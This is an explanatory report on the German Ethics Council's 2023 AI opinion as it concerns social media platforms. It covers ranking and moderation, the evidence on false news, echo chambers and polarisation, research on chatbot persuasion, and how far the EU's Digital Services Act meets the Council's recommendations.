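# The German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion on AI: social media platforms, public communication and opinion formation

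## What did the Council set out to judge, and how does it say platforms work?

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) published *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"), its opinion on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), on 20 March 2023. The Council is an independent body of experts that advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions in science and technology, and its opinions are not binding. Just under fifty pages of this opinion are about public communication and what happens to democratic debate when a few companies use algorithms to choose what people see and to police what they post.

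The opinion answers a request from parliament, made in October 2020 by Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, according to the launch statements in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (Buyx, 2023). Alena Buyx chaired the Council at the time. Judith Simon led the working group, with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin as her deputy, according to the Council's press release (German Ethics Council, 2023).

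The Council examined AI in four fields: medicine, schools, public administration and public communication. It deliberately chose fields where machines had taken over very different amounts of human work. They had taken over relatively little in schools, while the Council treats social media as the prime example of wholesale delegation to algorithms. The AI in question is mostly software that ranks and filters. In June 2024, the Council said its main focus had been software that supports decisions (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024).

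### Authorship as the yardstick

The Council asks of all four fields whether human authorship grows or shrinks when people hand a task to a machine. Authorship (*Autorschaft*) is a person's capacity to originate their own actions and judgements, guided by reasons. *Humans and Machines* (2023), the German Ethics Council's official English summary, ties the idea to reason, freedom and responsibility. Roughly, it argues that people can weigh reasons for acting and for believing, that someone who weighs them and could have decided otherwise is free, and that a free person is responsible for what they do.

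In the full German text, the Council holds that a reason has force of its own, independent of what the person already wants. This matters for social media because, on this view, a feed could satisfy every preference a user has ever shown and still give that user no reason to think or do anything.

On this view, machines have no authorship because they have no intentions and so, in the strict sense, do not act. Responsibility stays with the people who design, buy and run them. The Council concedes in a footnote that some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, reject its premises and think people can be responsible without having been free to do otherwise. Its discussion of platforms depends very little on that dispute, because its complaint there is about the conditions under which people form opinions.

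The Council's test is whether delegation expands what people can do, diminishes it, or replaces the person altogether. Replacement is always somebody's decision, but diminishment often happens without anyone wanting it. The Council describes three ways this occurs: people come to depend on a system, they adjust their behaviour to its demands, or older ways of doing the thing disappear. Gains and losses also tend to fall on different people, so a verdict on "society" is not much use. In the German Ethics Council press release, Simon advised identifying who ends up with more room to act and who with less.

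In the same press release, Buyx states a blunter rule, that AI must not replace people, but the Council's analysis of platforms does not really follow it. The Council finds that algorithms have almost completely replaced human editors in putting together personal feeds. It sees real benefits in this and never proposes bringing the editors back, but it objects to how the replacement works and whom it serves.

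The Council defines democracy as the collective self-determination of free and equal people, and infers that it needs individuals who are capable of self-determination. Citizens are supposed to offer one another reasons, argue over them and then decide together. The Council draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, and strategic action, in which they try to get an effect. It fears that when manipulation and counter-manipulation pile up, there may be little room left for weighing pros and cons. People would then vote more on reaction than on judgement.

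This is why the Council considers the possible loss of authorship a deeper problem than political manipulation or attacks on digital infrastructure, which many people see as the biggest threats. Journalists or prosecutors can catch a manipulator, but authorship can erode without one, while companies sell advertising, parties seek reach and users scroll.

The ranking is a philosophical judgement, not based on measurement. The Council admits that the wider fear, that people's thinking gradually adapts to the requirements of software, is poorly supported by data. The ranking also depends on a demanding view of democracy. Someone who sees elections mainly as a peaceful way to count preferences and remove bad governments will worry more about fraud and sabotage than about whether voters were moved by reasons. The Council does not argue against this view at any length.

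### From too many posts to a personal feed

Curation means selecting and ordering the content that a user sees. At a newspaper, a limited staff selects, checks and publishes the content. On a social network, users produce most of the material, which varies greatly in quality and is far too much for any editorial staff to read. The companies therefore use algorithms, which work in the background and assemble a different sequence for each person.

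An algorithm needs a criterion, which according to the Council comes from the platform's business model. Most platforms depend on advertising revenue. Advertisers pay to reach many people who might want their products, and that works best when the platform knows each user's interests precisely and users stay for a long time. Longer stays also give the platform more data about those interests. All this depends on tailored advertising selling better than untailored advertising, which the Council calls an assumption.

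Platforms therefore profile their users, collecting whatever they can about each person's background, interests, habits and contacts. They then apply collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of similar users and of people in their network. Suppose two users have enjoyed mostly the same gardening videos, and one of them now watches a clip about a tax protest to the end. The system can offer that clip to the other, who never searched for anything political. It then uses whether the second user lingers or scrolls past to slightly improve its next prediction.

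The system ranks posts by how likely they are to keep each user on the platform. New posts load endlessly at the bottom of the page, which also encourages people to stay, and notifications prompt them to return after they have left. Advertising blends into other content because companies run ordinary profiles alongside their adverts, anyone can pay to give an existing post more reach, and influencers with large followings review products for money.

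The Council argues that these steps promote sensational material even if no one prefers it, because startling or infuriating posts hold attention and the ranking favors posts that do. False news and hate speech also benefit, but research is divided on how much.

Leaving the large platforms is hard. When the Council wrote, Meta owned four of the ten most used services in the world (Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger), and Google owned YouTube, the second-largest social network. Other websites let people sign in with a Google or Facebook account. In some countries, Facebook's internet.org programme has offered people free mobile access to the internet since 2014, provided they register with Facebook. The Council calls such services infrastructure, and relying on them in this way is the kind of dependence its test covers.

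### What happened when Facebook changed the ranking

The Council's main worked example is a series of ranking changes that Facebook has announced, though the company never publishes its full ranking criteria. By the Council's account, the feed of 2006 listed posts from a user's contacts in chronological order. The "Like" button came in 2009, and posts with many likes moved up. In 2013 Facebook began to favour profiles the user often interacted with. In 2015 it cut the reach of posts that many users had marked as untrue. In 2016 it started to favour posts similar to those a person had spent time on, and in 2017 posts similar to those that had drawn new emoji reactions such as "Love" and "Angry".

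In 2018, Facebook gave more reach to posts that people shared often and that drew many reactions and much discussion in the comments. Its stated purpose was to encourage conversations and "meaningful interactions" and to bring people closer together.

Reactions and comments went up quickly, but the posts that spread best were contentious ones that drew the angry emoji or started heated arguments. A ranking that counts comments regardless of their tone favors such arguments, which usually produce more comments than warm conversations between friends.

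The public learned what Facebook knew about this from the "Facebook Files", a *Wall Street Journal* series that began in September 2021 and drew on material from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In an internal report titled "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithm Change", communications staff from parties in several countries said the reach of positive and factual posts had dropped, while attacks on opponents did well. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from a balanced mix of positive and negative to about 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India gave similar accounts. Some of these staff told Facebook that the change was bad for democracy and that they saw no way to opt out. According to the leaked material, Facebook's leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg, rejected measures to soften the effect and prioritized the company's economic interests.

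Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, replied within days that the Journal's series misrepresented the company's motives. He called it plainly false that Facebook conducts research and then ignores inconvenient findings. The Council does not mention his reply.

The Council's account of the internal report comes entirely from one newspaper article about leaked documents. The 80 percent figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party whose posts have become nastier has an obvious motive to blame the algorithm. But teams in very different countries described the same effect, and Facebook's own staff thought it worth reporting to colleagues, whom they had no need to impress. The change to the algorithm therefore seems to have altered what some parties posted, though the report doesn't measure how those posts affected voters.

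Another limitation is that the example clearly illustrates pressure to adapt but does not show loss of authorship, the danger that the Council ranks highest. The people who visibly lost room to act were professional campaigners. They understood what was happening to them and adapted knowingly, helped by the platform's analysis tools, which show a sender almost at once how a post is doing. For ordinary citizens, who do not see the ranking and have no such tools, loss of authorship remains an inference.

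### Deciding what stays up

Platforms have also partly automated content moderation, which means deciding which posts to delete, block or quietly show to fewer people. These decisions are governed by the law and by each platform's own community standards. The relevant law is mainly criminal law and the civil law that protects a person's reputation and private life. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large networks to remove or block obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, and it referred to the criminal code for what was illegal. The EU's Digital Services Act was about to replace at least part of the NetzDG when the Council wrote. Under its community standards, a company can also take down lawful posts.

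A review starts when a user reports a post or when software flags it, for instance for containing a certain keyword. A person or a program then has to check the post against the rules. The human checkers often work for outside contractors under precarious conditions. They look at killings, child abuse, cruelty to animals and suicides, and have a few seconds for each decision. In that time they have to tell whether a vile sentence is the poster's own view, a quotation the poster goes on to criticise, or satire.

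Software spares people from seeing such material and can handle the volume, but the Council judged that it handled context poorly. Whether a word is a racist insult depends on who says it to whom and in what setting, and automated tools often missed this, along with irony and sarcasm. This judgement applies to the tools of early 2023, which the Council noted were improving. The Council also cites American research in which automated systems flagged some groups' ways of speaking more readily than others'.

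The Council's other example of unfairness is a Facebook rule that protected "white men" from hate speech better than "black children". The news organisation ProPublica found the rule in training material for human reviewers. Race and sex were protected categories but age was not, so adding "children" to "black" removed the protection. A rule that ignores context produces absurd results whether a person or a machine applies it, so this example is weaker evidence against automation than the Council suggests.

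In another part of the Facebook Files, Facebook employees estimated that the company's algorithms had a success rate of only a few percent at identifying and containing hate speech.

So platforms remove too little, but they may also remove posts that break no rule, which critics call overblocking. If the law punishes a company for failing to delete an illegal post but not for deleting a lawful one, the company does best to delete even a post that it thinks has only a one-in-ten chance of being illegal. Critics of the NetzDG expected this to happen. The Council finds the argument plausible but does not claim more, because it is hard to check. Researchers would need access to the deleted posts and would then have to interpret each one in its context, which moderators themselves struggle to do.

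### Two ways of silencing people

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking. The Council faces a problem because both too little and too much moderation can have this effect. Abuse and threats drive people out of discussions, but people who expect their posts to be deleted or their accounts blocked may not bother to post. A stricter policy reduces the fear of abuse but increases the fear of deletion or blocking.

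The Deutscher Ethikrat supports the first half of this dilemma with some grim cases. Before and during the 2017 massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar, hate messages and calls for violence circulated on Facebook, which was practically the internet for much of the population, and the company's moderation fell far short. The Council grants that it is hard to prove in any single case that online incitement caused violence. It also cites surveys by the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, in which the share of people who notice hateful comments rose after 2016 and has stayed high since 2018. The surveys do not measure how many of these people then stop posting, and the Council has no figures at all on self-censorship out of fear of deletion. The dilemma holds logically, but one side of it could be a much larger problem than the other.

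The central case in the second half is Donald Trump, whose accounts Facebook and Twitter shut down after his supporters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. The Council asks whether a democracy should accept that private companies, some of them close to monopolists, decide who gets to speak. It does not say whether the companies were right to shut down Trump's accounts. Nida-Rümelin, who followed Buyx at the press conference, called the first question more fundamental.

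In German constitutional law, freedom of expression primarily protects citizens against the state, and a private platform may enforce its own rules, much as a homeowner may. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, limited this right on 29 July 2021 in two cases that Facebook users had brought over deleted posts and blocked accounts. According to the Council's summary, platforms must respect their users' basic rights even when they apply their own rules.

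Under the rulings, Facebook may, in principle, set standards stricter than the criminal law and may delete posts and block accounts that violate them. Its terms of use were nevertheless void because they did not guarantee users a hearing. Facebook has to inform a user of a deletion at least afterwards and of an account block in advance, give the reason, and let the user respond before it decides again. The court did not treat Facebook as if it were the state, but reached this result through contract law, by weighing the users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business.

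A right to be heard helps people whose lawful posts have been removed, but not people whom abuse has already driven away, because they have no deletion to contest. The Council does not settle how to balance the interests of these two groups, though it leans slightly towards protecting lawful posts from removal. It insists that the state should consistently counter chilling effects from excessive blocking, and it warns against algorithms that hastily exclude voices by appeal to supposedly trustworthy sources.

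### Who gains and who loses

Platform operators and advertisers benefit most clearly from curation, since personalised feeds let them reach a huge audience with great precision. The Council lists no loss for either group, but the example of the political parties in Facebook's internal report shows that curation can also narrow the options of paying customers and heavy users.

Platforms are convenient for users, who quickly find or are shown what interests them and so have more time for other things. Moderation has faults, but it lets them use a vast range of material without seeing too much horrific material. The Council gives particular weight to the benefits for people who had little access before, such as those in remote regions or with limited mobility, and for newcomers without an established name, who can now reach a large public directly.

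Most of the losses also fall on users. Some find it hard to stop using the platforms, and a few become dependent. The Council counts this as lost freedom when it keeps people from goals they had set themselves. That criterion is sensible because it doesn't count someone who spends an evening on videos and is content with it. The other loss is harder to notice. The algorithm decides what is relevant before the user starts to think, so the user compares fewer alternatives and may not know that there were any. The convenience and this loss both arise because the algorithm chooses for the user. The Council considers this worst where private commercial interests determine the criteria and outsiders can hardly check them.

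## How strong is the evidence that platforms harm information and debate?

The German Ethics Council divides the possible harms into those that affect the quality of the information people receive and those that affect the quality of their debate with one another. In its English summary, it writes that "no final conclusions can be drawn at present" about how widespread or strong either kind of effect is, partly because the data are unclear or contradictory.

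Most of the studies the Council cites count posts, links or shares. To show harm to democracy, researchers must also show that the platforms' ranking, rather than the users, produced the patterns in these counts, and that the patterns changed what people think or how they treat each other. Since 2023 researchers have tried to test this by altering people's feeds, and some of the Council's claims have held up better than others.

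### False news and angry words

The Council relies on a 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral for evidence on false news. They followed about 126,000 cascades (chains of retweets that start from a single post) for stories that fact-checkers had rated between 2006 and 2017. People were 70 percent more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, and true stories took six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, according to the summary in *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades reached as many as 100,000.

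The study is good evidence that falsehoods travel fast, but it does little to show that algorithms are responsible. Twitter showed posts in chronological order by default until 2016, so there was hardly any algorithmic ranking for most of the period studied. The researchers also found that automated accounts spread true and false stories at about the same rate, and concluded that people accounted for the difference in how the two spread.

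False stories can spread quickly and still be rare. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of the 2017 French presidential election, found 4,888 shares of links to known false stories among 60 million tweets, or about eight in every 100,000. On average, users shared each false story 27 times and each debunking only 7 times. The list of false stories came from the newspaper *Le Monde* and may have missed many, but it would have to have missed an enormous number for false stories to have been common.

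The Council is more confident that emotional and moral content has increased. Its main figure comes from William Brady and colleagues, who found in 2017 that each moral-emotional word in a tweet about a contested political topic was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. The increases compound, so three such words correspond to about 73 percent more retweets. The most effective words, which the Council lists in a footnote, include "hate" and "kill" but also "peace" and "safe", so the figure does not measure anger alone.

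The 20 percent figure is also a correlation, and it is disputed. In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested the model on other Twitter data and found that it predicted sharing no better than a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight. But Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media*, also found that emotional wording helps to explain which false rumours go viral. A 2025 study by Smitha Milli and colleagues provides better evidence about the ranking itself. It compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for users with what a chronological feed would have shown them. The algorithm picked more angry political posts and more attacks on the other side, and users did not prefer its political selection. Together with the effects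 of Facebook's 2018 ranking change, this makes emotional amplification the best supported of the Council's claims about information quality.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

A filter bubble forms when the algorithm that selects content for a personalised feed narrows the range of topics and views in it. The Council cites one study that found this effect and one that found almost none.

The first is a 2015 study by Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, who worked at Facebook. They examined 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics. The Council reports that the feed placed news from friends lower when it conflicted with the user's position. It does not give the size of the effect, which was small. Ranking cut such news by about 5 percent for conservatives and 8 percent for liberals. The researchers concluded that users' own choices limited their exposure to it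 more than the ranking did.

The contrary evidence comes from *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), a study of Google before the German election of September 2017. More than 1,500 volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched for 16 names of parties and politicians every four hours and sent the first page of results to the researchers. The results hardly differed from person to person. However, the volunteers were self-selected, and a search for a party's name mostly brings up the party's own pages, which leaves little to personalise. The study also tested a search engine rather than a social media feed, partly because social networks did not give the researchers the technical access to run the same test.

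They also list what a dangerous bubble would require: strong personalisation, little overlap between what different groups see, politically charged and one-sided content, and people who seldom use other sources. These conditions are demanding, and neither of the Council's two studies comes close to showing that all four hold.

An echo chamber is a network of like-minded people in which beliefs grow stronger through repetition and mutual approval. As evidence, the Council cites *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2021), which analysed more than 100 million posts and interactions by over a million users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. The researchers gave each user a score between −1 and +1, for example by averaging the political leanings of the news sites the user linked to, and compared it with the average score of the people that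 user was connected to. They then simulated a message spreading through the network like an infection. On Facebook and Twitter, users clustered with people who leaned their way and messages mostly reached the like-minded, but this did not happen on Reddit and Gab.

The Council suggests that the algorithm explains the contrast, because Reddit orders discussions by votes rather than personal profiles. But the platforms differ in many other ways. The researchers connected two Facebook users if both had commented on the same post, so some of the clustering must reflect which pages people chose to visit. Cinelli and colleagues also note that Reddit and Gab may each be one big echo chamber, since Reddit users leaned left overall and Gab users leaned right.

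In *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers*, Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi (2024) found that only about 0.35 percent of users in the Italian Twitter debate about Covid-19 vaccination were in echo chambers, but that these users produced nearly a third of the retweets. A small, very active minority can make a debate look far more divided than the people reading it are.

At the launch of the opinion, Nida-Rümelin said that a narrowing of the range of information and opinion "is" the result of personalised feeds. He presented this as a fact, although it is one of the weaker claims in the chapter. He did concede that researchers dispute how far digital communication endangers democracy.

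### What happens when researchers change the feed

The largest tests so far took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The first results appeared in 2023. In one experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources in the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users by roughly a third for three months. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), this did not produce the predicted fall in polarised or extreme attitudes. Another experiment removed reshared posts, which, according to the paper's title, "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions". In a third, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched users to a chronological feed. People spent less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their attitudes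 did not measurably change.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against election falsehoods during the study. The ordinary feed therefore showed less content from untrustworthy sources than usual, and the comparison made Facebook's algorithm look better at limiting such content than it normally was.

The other objection is that a short experiment cannot remove all of an algorithm's influence. Over many years, an algorithm may have shaped whom a user follows, according to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), and three months of different ranking leave that network in place. A chronological feed also still contains posts that the user's friends found in their own algorithmic feeds and shared.

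*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X that supports this objection. Researchers randomly assigned active users to the chronological feed or X's curated feed. Users who moved from the chronological to the curated feed became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Moving the other way had no comparable effect. The curated feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the Meta one did, can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other political side.

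Changing the content of the feed did affect polarisation in two experiments. During the 2024 US campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in users' X feeds for ten days, without the company's help. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Polarisation and two other outcomes changed significantly, out of ten chosen in advance.

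The two-point effect is small, and nobody knows whether it lasts. Still, these experiments support the Council's worry about hostile content more than its worry about like-minded content. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies, including most of the causal ones, link digital media to more polarisation, so the null results from 2020 do not settle the question.

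### Does contact divide people more than isolation?

The Council offers an explanation of polarisation that does not depend on bubbles, drawn from a 2022 paper by the sociologist Petter Törnberg that rests on a computer model. Each simulated person belongs to a party and has other traits, which they copy from people they meet, preferring those who already resemble them. When people meet only their neighbours, each place develops its own mixture of traits, so supporters of rival parties in the same town still have plenty in common. When they can interact with similar people anywhere, as they can online, their other traits gradually line up with their party, until the country is divided into two camps that share very little.

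This fits a kind of division that political scientists have measured in the United States. According to *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, voters' feelings about the other party have clearly grown colder, and many would now be unhappy if a relative married someone from that party, though it is debatable whether voters' policy views have moved apart.

The Council adds to Törnberg's account that platforms constantly show people their opponents at their most threatening or contemptible, and that this friction gradually makes people less willing to listen. Nobody in Törnberg's model insults anyone, and the camps form even though each meeting makes two people more alike. The model therefore does not establish the Council's claim about hostility, though the experiments that reordered posts on X give that claim some support.

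Experiments on contact with the other side have had mixed results. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* reports that when Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American partisans to follow accounts from the opposing camp, Republicans became more polarised, and Democrats moved the same way but not significantly. In a two-month experiment on Facebook, news from outlets on the opposing side reduced dislike of that side. In Britain, Sara Hobolt and colleagues invited people to discuss immigration in small groups on Zoom. Like-minded groups became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, while mixed groups became less hostile. Calm contact with an opponent seems to help, but a stream of partisan posts may not. The British result also suggests that echo chambers harden opinion where they exist, even without an algorithm.

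### YouTube

In this chapter, the Council's least cautious claim about information quality is that researchers have proved that YouTube's algorithms suggest increasingly extreme content over time and that viewing habits change accordingly. It cites *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the political ones into three communities of increasing extremity: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of contrarian academics and podcasters, the "Alt-lite", and the white supremacist "Alt-right". Across more than 72 million comments, they found that people who had commented only on the milder channels consistently moved on to Alt-right ones. This is good evidence of migration, but the evidence about the algorithm's role is much weaker. The researchers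 collected recommendations only between May and July 2019, so they could not show a change over time, and they had no users' viewing histories. They could reach Alt-right videos only through channel recommendations, not through video recommendations.

Later audits disagree. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reports that about 5 percent of paths in the Ribeiro study led from moderate to extreme channels, and argues that testing with accounts that have no viewing history probably understates the problem. Its researchers trained automated accounts by having them watch videos, and found that recommendations led right-leaning accounts in particular towards more radical material. Annie Chen and colleagues tracked real Americans in 2020, after YouTube had changed its system to recommend less borderline content. They reported in 2023 that most views of extremist channels came from people who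 already held resentful views and often subscribed to the channels, and that YouTube rarely recommended such videos to anyone else. The claim that the algorithm draws in ordinary viewers has lost support since the Council made it, at least for the period after 2019.

### Bots and Cambridge Analytica

The Council reports large figures for manipulation on platforms. By one estimate, bots (automated accounts) spread two thirds of the links to popular websites on Twitter. Bots and fake accounts produced up to 27 percent of posts about the 2018 Mexican elections, and Russian content reached about 150 million people on Facebook and Instagram around the 2016 US election.

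Counting bots is harder than it appears from these figures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detection program catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the humans. It will flag 18 bots and 49 people, so nearly three quarters of the accounts it flags are human. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer, then the most popular such program, on accounts they already knew to be bots or humans. In 2020 they reported errors serious enough to undermine studies that relied on it. The Council mentions only that detecting fake profiles is a constantly evolving challenge.

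Content can also reach many people without influencing them. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked survey answers to the Twitter feeds of American users in 2016 and found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian influence accounts. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study does not cover Facebook, but it makes a large audience a weaker reason to infer a large effect.

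Microtargeting means tailoring messages to small groups or individuals using profiles built from their data. The Council's example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy founded in 2013 whose clients included Donald Trump and Ted Cruz. A questionnaire app on Facebook had gathered data from its users and from their contacts, who knew nothing about it. The company said it could infer voters' personalities from such data and tailor messages to match. The Council notes that nobody ever clearly demonstrated that this worked and that the company probably exaggerated to attract business. In 2016 the company also used a cruder method, showing Black Americans negative material about Hillary Clinton to discourage them from voting.

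So the scandal exposed misuse of data and covert campaigning, but it did not show that psychological targeting swings elections. The Council's fallback argument is that merely knowing someone is trying to manipulate voters this way can damage trust. That is plausible, but it implies that critics who overstate the power of microtargeting also do some damage to trust.

### Chatbots

The chapter on public communication mentions ChatGPT once, misspelled, in a footnote about the working conditions of content moderators. The Council nevertheless opened its flyer for the opinion with ChatGPT, which had come out four months earlier.

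The evidence that chatbots can persuade people is now stronger than the evidence for microtargeting was in 2023. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and prompting raised it by up to 27 percent, while tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. This complicates the Council's idea of authorship, since people who change their minds in such a conversation are responding to reasons, some of them false. There is less evidence on AI-run accounts. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University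 of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. Their draft reported that the comments were far more successful at changing minds than those of human users, but they dropped plans to publish after protests.

The Council returned to the subject in June 2024 with an online event about AI-generated images. In the programme, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Macht und Bilder* (2024), Judith Simon warned that fakes can deceive people and that people may also stop believing true reports. One guest, the philosopher Lisa Herzog, argued that the mere possibility of such fakes can destroy trust. Another, the journalism researcher Juliane Lischka, called for technical systems that trace a picture from the camera to publication. These systems would help with faked pictures, but not with factual errors in a chatbot's well-argued answers.

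### Acting before the evidence is in

The Council accepts that the extent of filter bubbles and echo chambers is unclear, but concludes that society should counter them decisively because the processes they threaten are essential to democracy.

There is a good case for regulating platforms before the evidence is conclusive. Governments often act on uncertain risks when the damage could be large and hard to reverse, and people who have stopped hearing other views may not notice what they have lost. The platforms also hold much of the missing data, so if regulators waited for better evidence, a company could delay regulation by keeping researchers out. Experiments that last three months may also miss a harm that builds up over ten years.

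*Demokratie in der digitalen Transformation*, a volume on digital democracy from the German foundation Körber-Stiftung, makes the bolder claim that filter bubbles endanger democracy because the shared struggle for the better argument is part of what democracy is. This assumes that filter bubbles exist on a scale that matters, which the evidence leaves open.

The main difficulty is that the right remedy depends on what divides people. If it is isolation, platforms should show them more of their opponents' posts. If it is hostile contact, that remedy makes things worse, as it seems to have done for the Republicans in Bail's experiment. A chronological feed also has drawbacks, judging by the extra untrustworthy content that Guess and colleagues found. Uncertainty about the harm therefore makes it unclear what platforms should change, however important democracy is.

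The evidence does justify measures that are useful whichever account is right, such as giving researchers access to data, and measures that users can reverse themselves. The Council's proposal to give users the option of seeing opposing views is reversible, because anyone could turn the option off if it only made them angrier.

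## What rules did it ask for, and what does the law now provide?

Nine of the German Ethics Council's ten recommendations on public communication concern existing commercial platforms. Most of these relate to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in October 2022. The Council found useful approaches in the DSA but judged that "they do not yet go far enough".

In March 2023 the Council could judge the EU's Digital Services Act only by its wording. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the first of these did not have to comply until the end of August 2023. After more than three years of practice, the Act can now be judged more fairly.

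| Request (recommendation) | Gap the Council saw in March 2023 | Law in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of curation and moderation, with outside checks (1, 2, 4) | Reports too vague to reveal bias | Yearly audits and risk reports, reasons for each removal, no published ranking formulas | Largely |
| Researchers' access to platform data (3, 4) | Access rules too narrow | Access to public data, and to internal data since October 2025 | Largely in law, much less in practice |
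| Limits on profiling and data trading (5, 6) | Political advertising law still a proposal, no data law concerned with public debate | Strict consent rules for political targeting, business model intact | Partly |
| Pluralism duties for dominant firms (7) | For some members, media law that did not reach far enough into platforms | Limited protection for news media against discrimination | Partly, but not the wider duties some members wanted |
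| Choice of feed, prompts before sharing (8, 9) | No specific law named | One feed without profiling, prompts voluntary | Partly |

### Disclosure and outside checks

The Council wanted outsiders to be able to understand how a platform decides to remove a post, including its criteria and whether software or a person decided. It considered deletion statistics uninformative and purely voluntary measures insufficient, especially non-binding review by bodies that the companies appoint.

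Under Article 17 of the DSA, platforms must tell users why they removed a post, reduced its reach or blocked an account, and must disclose any use of automated tools. They also send this information to a public database of billions of entries, where outsiders can see how often software made the decision. But the entries do not contain the posts, so nobody can tell from them whether a removal was justified, and overblocking is still about as hard to measure as it was in 2023.

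The pressure to overblock has eased somewhat in Germany. The Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz (DDG), which adapts German law to the DSA, took effect in May 2024 and largely replaced the NetzDG, ending its 24-hour deadline. The DSA sets no such deadline and gives users a free complaint procedure in which platforms may not rely on software alone to decide. But a platform that knows about an illegal post and leaves it up can still become liable, so deletion often remains the safer choice.

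For curation, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria of their ranking and why some matter more than others. They need not give figures, but in spring 2023 Twitter voluntarily published weights from its ranking formula. The formula multiplied the estimated probability of each reaction by a weight and added up the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, so a post with a 2 percent chance of a reply and a 10 percent chance of a like scored 0.27 for the reply and only 0.05 for the like. Someone who knows only that replies and likes both count cannot tell how strongly such a formula rewards posts that start arguments.

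Regulators can see more than the public. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can demand data and explanations of their algorithms. Under Articles 34 and 35, these platforms must assess each year whether their services endanger fundamental rights, elections or public debate, among other things, and must reduce the risks they find. Article 37 also requires a yearly independent audit. The companies must publish the reports, though they may remove confidential passages. The Council asks for binding outside review of this kind in Recommendation 1, but the law it criticised already required it.

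The weakness is that companies write the risk assessments themselves and choose and pay their auditors. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that Meta identified scam advertising as a risk in its first four annual assessments for Facebook and Instagram, yet the risk remained largely unchanged while millions of deceptive adverts drew billions of views in the EU. Meta can still contest the finding. Self-assessment will probably work even less well for damage to public debate, which is far harder to recognise than a scam advert.

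The Commission's largest DSA fines have little to do with opinion formation. In July 2026 it fined the online shop AliExpress €550 million, its biggest DSA penalty at that point, over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). It also fined Temu, another online shop, €200 million (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026).

Cases about feeds have so far concentrated on children and compulsive use, the two themes Sarah K (2026) identifies in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. In July the Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). In November it told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok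 to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026), though a post by the European Commission (2026) describes the finding as preliminary. None of these cases settles whether a ranking that favours hostile political posts breaks the law.

### Can trade secrets still keep researchers out?

In Recommendation 3, the Council says that platforms should not be able to refuse researchers data with blanket references to trade secrets. Under the DSA, qualifying researchers can now ask a platform directly for publicly visible data, such as public posts and their share counts. For internal data, such as records of which users saw which posts, they apply to a national authority, which vets them and then sends the platform a request.

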